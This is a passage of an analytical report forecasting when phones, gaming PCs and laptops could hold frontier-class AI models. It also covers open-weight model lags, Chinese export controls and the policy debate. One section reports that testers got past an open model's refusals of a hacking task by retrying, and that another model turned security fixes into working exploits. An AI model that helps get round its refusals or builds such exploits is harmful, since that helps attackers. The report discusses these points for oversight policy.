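| High-end phone | GLM-5.2 | 2047 | 2034 | 2032 |
| | 5 trillion | 2059 | 2047 | 2044 |
| Gaming PC (card only) | GLM-5.2 | 2042 | yes | yes |
| | 5 trillion | 2055 | yes | yes |
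| Laptop with 128 GB | GLM-5.2 | 2032 | yes | yes |
| | 5 trillion | 2041 | 2029 | yes |
| Small AI desktop | GLM-5.2 | 2033 | yes | yes |
| | 5 trillion | 2044 | 2034 | yes |

Memory capacity is the last requirement each device will meet, usually well after the others. An expensive laptop or a small desktop should be able to run GLM-5.2 unchanged in the early 2030s. A phone almost certainly won't by 2040 unless it gets a new kind of memory. The best candidate is high-bandwidth flash, which would make all the projected dates for phone memory irrelevant if it used less than half the energy per bit of today's phone memory.

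### How large a frontier-class model is today

The calculation for the same ability also needs a starting model size, and GLM-5.2 is too weak for its size to be used. Artificial Analysis gives it 17.7 per cent on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard reasoning and knowledge questions, and 1 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of long computing tasks. The best scores on those tests in October were 68 and 67 per cent (Artificial Analysis, 2026). GLM-5.3, which is the same size as GLM-5.2, scored 32 on the new version of the overall index, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5.

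The 5-trillion-parameter model is therefore a safer starting point, though it may be too large. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts scores from different years on one scale. Amazon's open model Ergo, with 1.1 trillion parameters, scored 323 in December, the same as Claude Fable 5 in June. By then, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. So 1.1 trillion parameters were enough to match the frontier of six months earlier, at least on this index.

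### How quickly models shrink

Measurements of how fast models shrink differ by a factor of four even on ordinary benchmarks. Under the densing law, the size needed for a given level of performance halves every 3.5 months. Osman (2026), founder of the local-AI company Osmantic, says in the talk *The Desktop Frontier* that Qwen's 27-billion-parameter models surpassed the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 after about 21 months, a halving roughly every five months, but names no test for this. In *The LLM Time Machine*, jhammant compared the best models for one 128 GB MacBook Pro. Between September 2024 and April 2026, the best model's size fell from 72 billion parameters to 27 billion, a halving every 13 months. But its score on MMLU-Pro also rose from 71 to 86, so the size needed for a fixed score must have fallen faster.

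Knowledge is much harder to compress. Li's central estimate would allow a 28-fold reduction by 2040, but the true rate could be zero. Reductions of 3, 10 and 30 times are therefore reasonable cases for a model that has to match today's frontier using only its own weights. These reductions would shrink a 5-trillion-parameter model to about 1.7 trillion, 500 billion and 167 billion parameters.

### Three cases for the same ability

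The slow case combines the smallest reduction with memory that doubles every seven years. By 2040, that rate gives the same amount of memory as five years without growth followed by a return to the phone's usual pace. The middle case uses the past rate of memory growth in phones and gaming cards, and the fast case uses that of the large MacBook Pro.

| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory doubles every | 7 years | 4.5 years | 3.3 years |
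| Size of a frontier-class model | 833 GB | 250 GB | 83 GB |
| High-end phone (16 GB) | 2066 | 2044 | 2034 |
| Gaming card (32 GB) | 2059 | 2040 | 2031 |
| Laptop or small desktop (128 GB) | 2045 | 2031 | already enough memory |

These are the dates when each device would have enough memory, assuming the smaller model exists by then. In the fast case, a 128 GB laptop already has enough memory, but nobody has trained the model yet.

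If GLM-5.2's ability were enough, consumer devices could run a suitable model much sooner. A tenfold reduction in size would bring GLM-5.2 down to 38 GB, which a gaming card could hold in about a year and a phone could hold in 2032 in the middle case.

Changing one assumption of the middle case at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change to the middle case | Phone | Gaming card | Laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
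| None | 2044 | 2040 | 2031 |
| Memory doubles every 7 years | 2054 | 2047 | 2033 |
| Memory doubles every 3.3 years | 2040 | 2036 | 2030 |
| Model shrinks 3-fold | 2052 | 2048 | 2039 |
| Model shrinks 30-fold | 2037 | 2033 | now |
| Model shrinks 100-fold | 2029 | now | now |
| Model starts at 1.1 trillion parameters | 2034 | 2030 | now |

Model size matters most, partly because its plausible range is so wide. Memory growth matters nearly as much for the phone, which needs the most doublings, but hardly at all for the laptop.

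The 100-fold row is for a model of 50 billion parameters that looks up most of its facts. It would take up 25 GB, and a high-end phone could have that much memory before 2030, so the date would depend on when developers can train such a model. The model size needed for the same reasoning ability would have to halve six or seven more times, which would take about two years at the densing law's pace and about seven at the pace jhammant's comparison implies. That suggests a date between the end of 2028 and 2034, but it rests on the large assumption that search can replace most of what a bigger model knows.

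### Small models can use more energy

Once phones have enough memory, power will probably be the next obstacle, because small models tend to generate more tokens, and each token uses energy. Tunguz gave 25 venture-capital tasks to DeepSeek V4 Flash in the cloud and to Qwen3.8 27B on a laptop, and another model graded the answers. Both averaged 8.0 out of 9, but Qwen3.8 27B wrote 369 tokens per task, compared with 159 for V4 Flash.

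The energy difference is larger than that, because Qwen3.8 27B also reads about twice as much data per token. When serving one user at a time, it therefore reads nearly five times as much per answer, or about 5,000 GB. Reading that much at 5 picojoules per bit takes 200 joules, which a phone would need 50 seconds to supply. This comparison relies on one user's test of fairly short tasks, and speculative decoding would help the dense model more. Even so, a mixture of experts with more total parameters but fewer active ones might suit a phone better, if the phone has enough memory.

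### Published forecasts

Most people who publish forecasts for local AI expect it much sooner. Osman predicts that one 32 GB RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by about the end of 2027, and calls this conservative. Pateder, in *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, expects a model as capable as Claude Fable 5 to fit on a 16 GB laptop by early 2029. In an August X post that Hesamation (2026) shared, Yuchen Jin predicted that a gaming PC would run "Fable 5-class intelligence locally at decent speed" by the end of 2027.

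These forecasts all depend on models shrinking, not on better hardware. Pateder deliberately leaves out hardware improvements, and Osman's forecast is for a card already on sale. The table shows how fast models would have to shrink, based on Li's estimate of 3.5 trillion parameters for Fable 5. It assumes that, after leaving room for the cache and other software, the RTX 5090 can hold about 40 billion parameters and a 16 GB laptop about 20 billion.

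| Forecast | Reduction needed | Time allowed | Size must halve every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osman: GLM-5.2's ability on an RTX 5090 | 753 to 40 billion (19-fold) | 18 months | 4.3 months |
| Jin: Fable 5's ability on a gaming PC | 3,500 to 284 billion (12-fold) | 16 months | 4.4 months |
| Pateder: Fable 5's ability in 16 GB | 3,500 to 20 billion (175-fold) | about 31 months | 4.2 months |

The three forecasts agree closely, and all imply slightly slower progress than the densing law, which Osman cites. So they amount to one forecast that something close to the densing law will continue for another year or two.

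The evidence for Jin's row in the table is that a PC with an RTX 4090 ran Llama 3 70B at about 2 tokens a second in 2024, and one with an RTX 5090 now runs DeepSeek V4 Flash at about 24. V4 Flash takes up 142 GB, so most of it must be in the PC's system memory, and the table assumes that a future model could be as large. Much of the speed-up came from the switch to a mixture of experts, which cut the data read per token from 35 GB to 6.5 GB. Hesamation added, presumably as a joke, that Mythos-level models would run on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobby computer, by 2027.

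Osman's forecast has held up best so far. Qwen3.8 27B's score in August fulfilled it 16 months early on the old Artificial Analysis index. On the October version of the index, though, the same model scores only 20, well short of GLM-5.3's 32. A model that runs on the RTX 5090 still seems likely to match GLM-5.2 on nearly everything except stored facts by the end of 2027.

The other two forecasts, Jin's and Pateder's, are harder to meet. Ergo's result makes them more plausible, because it suggests that matching Fable 5 takes only 1.1 trillion parameters today. Jin's forecast would then require a fourfold reduction in parameters in 13 months, which is plausible for a PC with about 192 GB of system memory but very unlikely for the graphics card alone. Pateder's would still require a 55-fold reduction in about two years. Pateder assumes that open models trail the frontier by about four months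 on benchmarks and expects parity in real use 6 to 12 months after the forecast date, in late 2029 or early 2030. Even that looks early for tasks that depend on broad knowledge, because 20 billion parameters can store so few facts.

Osman also cites an earlier prediction, made in December 2025, that one 96 GB RTX PRO 6000 would run a model as good as Claude Opus 4.5. Osman considers that it came true by March but names no benchmark, so this is weak evidence.

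Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, measured how far open models of any size trailed closed ones on the Artificial Analysis index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through it reached zero on 3 December 2026, a date that has now passed. Dborin did not believe this projection, and repeating the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks showed that the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months.

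On 3 December, Raschka found that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on the Progress Index. The line was wrong and Dborin's doubts were right, although a lag of three months is somewhat better than five. The choice of tests made a large difference here too. When Artificial Analysis moved most of its index to private questions in October, the gap between the best open and closed models widened from 3 points to 12. For this reason, forecasts based on public benchmarks, including all three in the table, should probably be discounted.

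Hugging Face extended its trend for the 128 GB MacBook Pro and projected an index score of about 75 by May 2027. It warned that the index might be revised before then, and the October revision has made the forecast hard to check.

In *The Inference Shift*, medallurgy (2026) expects cheap devices to take over much of the work of running AI models within five to seven years. According to the essay, a box with 64 GB of memory and $60 to $115 worth of parts could run frontier-class models whose weights are all minus one, zero or one. But medallurgy acknowledges that the largest published model of this kind has about 8 billion parameters and that nobody knows whether the method works at frontier scale.

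The box would also have too little memory. At 1.6 bits per weight, GLM-5.2 would take up about 150 GB, more than twice the box's 64 GB. The essay budgets $30 to $60 for that 64 GB, which would have cost about $950 at this summer's retail price for desktop memory. Manufacturers pay less than shoppers and prices will probably fall, but the model would also have to shrink a great deal for such a box to work by 2033.

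## What would local models change if data centres keep moving ahead?

The dates so far assume a fixed target, the best models of December 2026. A consumer device almost certainly won't match the frontier of 2040, because data centres will keep improving too.

### How fast the frontier is growing

The computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that pace, training compute grows as much in about two and a half years as chips' performance per watt might grow by 2040. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, or roughly 700 million phones that each sustain 2 trillion operations a second.

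This growth will probably slow. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of it, and Epoch AI estimates that runs will reach their useful limit of about nine months around 2027. Money is the other constraint. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's total. Epoch AI calculates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that this can last only a few more years. Once the top laboratories use most of the world's AI chips, fourfold growth would require total spending to more than double every year, and it is already close to $1 trillion.

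Frontier models would stay ahead of local ones even if spending on data centres grew more slowly. In the central scenario of Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), spending on hardware for the largest training run grows by only 20 per cent a year after 2030. People's phone budgets hardly grow. At that rate, even if phone chips improved as fast as data-centre chips, the data centre's advantage would grow sixfold between 2030 and 2040.

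Laboratories also use more computing for each answer, though the growth is harder to measure. Epoch AI reported in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply, which could be because each answer uses more tokens or because there are more users. The extra tokens do improve a model's ability. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research in which raising the token limit for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from 2 million to 10 million increased its time horizon (the length of task it can handle, measured in human working time) from 3.1 to 10.5 hours.

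A laptop that writes 45 tokens a second would need two and a half days to write 10 million tokens. In a data centre, 100 agents that split the work evenly and each wrote 50 tokens a second would finish in 33 minutes. Not every task can be split so evenly, but agents can often try different approaches at once and keep the best result. Batching lets a data centre run many agents efficiently, whereas agents on one laptop have to share its memory bandwidth.

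### The access effect and the performance effect

Abilities can spread to more people while the best-funded developers stay ahead. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this with a simple model of training:

- computing budget = f_h(investment)
- performance = f_a(computing budget)

Here f_h describes how much computing a given sum of money buys, and f_a describes how well algorithms turn computing into performance. As both improve over time, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can afford it. This is called the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys higher performance, including for the developer with the largest budget.

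Suppose that training a model with some ability, X, costs $1 billion today, and that the cost falls tenfold every two years. This is close to the rates that Pilz and colleagues cite, with chips doubling in performance per dollar every two years and image-recognition algorithms halving the computing they need every nine months. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in effective computing adds one point of performance. The table shows how far above or below X three developers would be:

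| Training budget | Today | After 4 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, $1 billion | 0 | +2 | +5 |
| Company, $10 million | −2 | 0 | +3 |
| Individual, $10,000 | −5 | −3 | 0 |

The company reaches X after four years and the individual after ten, but the laboratory's lead over each never shrinks. If the laboratory also tripled its budget every year for the first four years, it would then be at about +3.9 instead of +2.

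In Epoch AI's 2025 projection, the number of notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would rise from about 30 at the start of 2027 to more than 200 at the start of 2030. Over the same three years, the compute used in the largest training run would grow almost a hundredfold.

The same logic applies to running models. If a better method let a 50-billion-parameter model do what now takes 500 billion, a laptop owner would benefit, but a data centre could use the same method on a 5-trillion-parameter model.

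Data-centre models' lead over local ones matters less once a task reaches a performance ceiling. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model adds almost nothing. Transcription and sorting email will probably reach that ceiling on phones well before 2040. In a contest such as trading or a lawsuit, though, even a small advantage can decide who wins.

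The model also assumes that everyone gets new methods at the same time, but laboratories increasingly keep theirs secret. OpenAI described how it built GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost nothing about GPT-4's design in 2023. Even less realistically, the model assumes that people use only models they have trained themselves. If a laboratory publishes a free model with ability X, an individual with $10,000 doesn't have to wait ten years for it, although the model still has to fit on their computer.

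### Who would supply the model?

A device that could run a frontier-class model is of little use for that purpose unless someone supplies the model. Apple and Google can build their own models into phones without publishing the weights. Everyone else needs open weights, and the leading laboratories don't release the weights of their best models. Masnick (2026) points out in *open weights* that OpenAI and Google have released only much weaker open models, and that Anthropic had released none by July 2026. Most of the strongest open models come from China. One of them, Kimi K3, ranked fourth among all models in mid-July, according to the Atlantic Council.

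Estimates of how far the best open models trail the best closed ones depend on the test:

| Test | Lag |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks, July 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI's simulated attack on a company network, July 2026 | almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI's furniture-assembly test, September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
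| Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The AISI results come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The furniture test uses photos of IKEA builds and comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The last two rows come from *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The private benchmarks are probably the better guide to real use.

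The four-month figure may also be too low. Epoch AI measured a gap of 8 points on an index on which frontier scores have been rising by 14 points a year, so the gap is equivalent to about seven months of progress.

The lag could grow if China restricts releases. In July its Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, and the options included barring public release, according to Reuters, as described by CNAS (2026). On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology, but not access through an API, which lets customers use a model on the developer's servers. If publishing weights counts as deployment, foreigners might be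 able to use a top Chinese model through an API but not download it.

Smaller models may escape China's proposed export controls. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes controls that focus on the strongest systems. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, see a policy emerging in which companies can release basic models freely, frontier models need a security review, and the most sensitive ones stay in China. Small models might still come under review later if they improve faster than the government raises its limits.

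The policy is not settled, and China has reasons to keep models open. Cheung and Wang argue that open releases help offset China's shortage of computing power and give Chinese chipmakers a model to design for. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping called for both openness and control in the same July speech.

American companies can also make it harder to catch up. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes several measures against distillation, including Anthropic's decision in October to stop users from editing their conversation history with Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that distillation helps keep Chinese models within a few months of American ones. If he is right, effective barriers would lengthen the lag. The lag would shorten if spending at the frontier grew more slowly,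 or if any well-funded company published its best model.

A single publisher can make a model's weights publicly available, and nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them. Given a lag of less than a year between the best models and open ones, an open model as capable as the best of December 2026 will very likely exist by the end of 2027. Someone must also train and publish a version small enough to run on a consumer device, which is a harder condition to meet.

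### Oversight without a provider

A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, filter dangerous requests and close accounts. AISI explains that these measures depend on controlling access, so they stop working when anyone can download the weights. A developer can still train a model to refuse harmful requests, but users can often reverse that training. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past these refusals by trying again a few times.

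Large open models can still be partly controlled, because most people have to rent servers to run them. Pilz and colleagues suggest that cloud companies should check who their customers are, watch for suspicious activity and shut down models that cause harm. None of these measures would work on a model running on a laptop. The laptop's low speed would limit what one person could do in a day, but someone planning an attack could leave it running for weeks.

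Open models can already do damage. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

More oversight therefore has to happen before a model's release. A dangerous ability usually appears first in a closed frontier model, which gives defenders some warning. For hacking, that warning is four to seven months according to AISI's results, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The delay is longer for consumer devices, since the models they can run trail the best open models. Pilz and colleagues suggest using this time to test frontier models, share the results with governments and use the models to build defences. For biological weapons, they also suggest controls on laboratory equipment and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would work whatever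 model an attacker used.

### The argument over open models

In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei expressed concern that people will use powerful open models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, because guardrails and monitoring are so hard to apply to them. He opposes a ban on open models but wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Masnick thinks this position amounts to a ban.

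Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter signed by more than 200 companies, argues for open models mainly on the grounds of control and competition. It says organisations can keep their own data, adapt a model to their needs and avoid depending on one supplier. It also concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them. AISI lists similar benefits and adds that a provider can't change or withdraw a model that a customer already holds. A local model also works without an internet connection.

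Independence from cloud providers became a practical concern in June 2026, when a US export-control order cut off access to one of Anthropic's cloud models. The Next Web calls it the first export control aimed at particular AI models instead of chips. About 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse it. A similar order against a local model could stop future downloads, but it could not switch off copies that people already had.

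The two sides also disagree about whether open models help attackers or defenders more. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, and his company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports both views. Amodei's argument seems stronger for biology, where an attacker might need only a capable model and widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

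The main proposals of 2026 deal with publishing, exporting or buying models, not with what people run at home. The Trump administration considered sanctions on Chinese laboratories after Kimi K3 came out, Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The administration had not imposed them by mid-October, and Zhou describes a narrower approach that includes limits on government purchases. The White House's voluntary framework for testing frontier models reportedly leaves out open ones. Hedlin argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) that the United States should make safer open models a national priority, and notes that some open models already run on personal devices.

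Mandatory testing based on a model's abilities would come closest to covering local models. Models small enough for a laptop would eventually cross a fixed test threshold. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) explains that it is unclear whether model weights count as speech in the United States, so a licensing system could face a constitutional challenge there.

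### Would people choose a local model?

Buying a computer just to run a large model rarely saves money. The $10,000 Mac Studio could generate at most about 40 tokens a second with GLM-5.2. Used for an hour a day over four years, it would cost about $47 per million tokens, before electricity. AISI estimated that a test run of 100 million tokens with the same model in the cloud cost $46, or $0.46 per million. Most of those tokens were probably input, which is cheaper than output. But even at ten times that cloud price, the Mac would have to generate tokens for about ten hours a day to pay for itself over the four years.

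The cost calculation changes if the model fits on a device someone already owns. A laptop drawing 60 W and running Qwen3.8 27B at 45 tokens a second uses about 0.37 kilowatt-hours per million tokens, or roughly seven cents of electricity. At that price, privacy, battery life and the quality of the answers matter more than cost.

Many people will therefore probably use local models simply because their phone or laptop comes with one. The device could handle routine requests itself and send hard ones to the cloud, much as the industry letter recommends keeping frontier models for frontier problems. A hospital or law firm that can't let its data leave the building might accept a weaker model for everything. A trader or security researcher would still pay for the cloud to keep up with rivals using the best models available.
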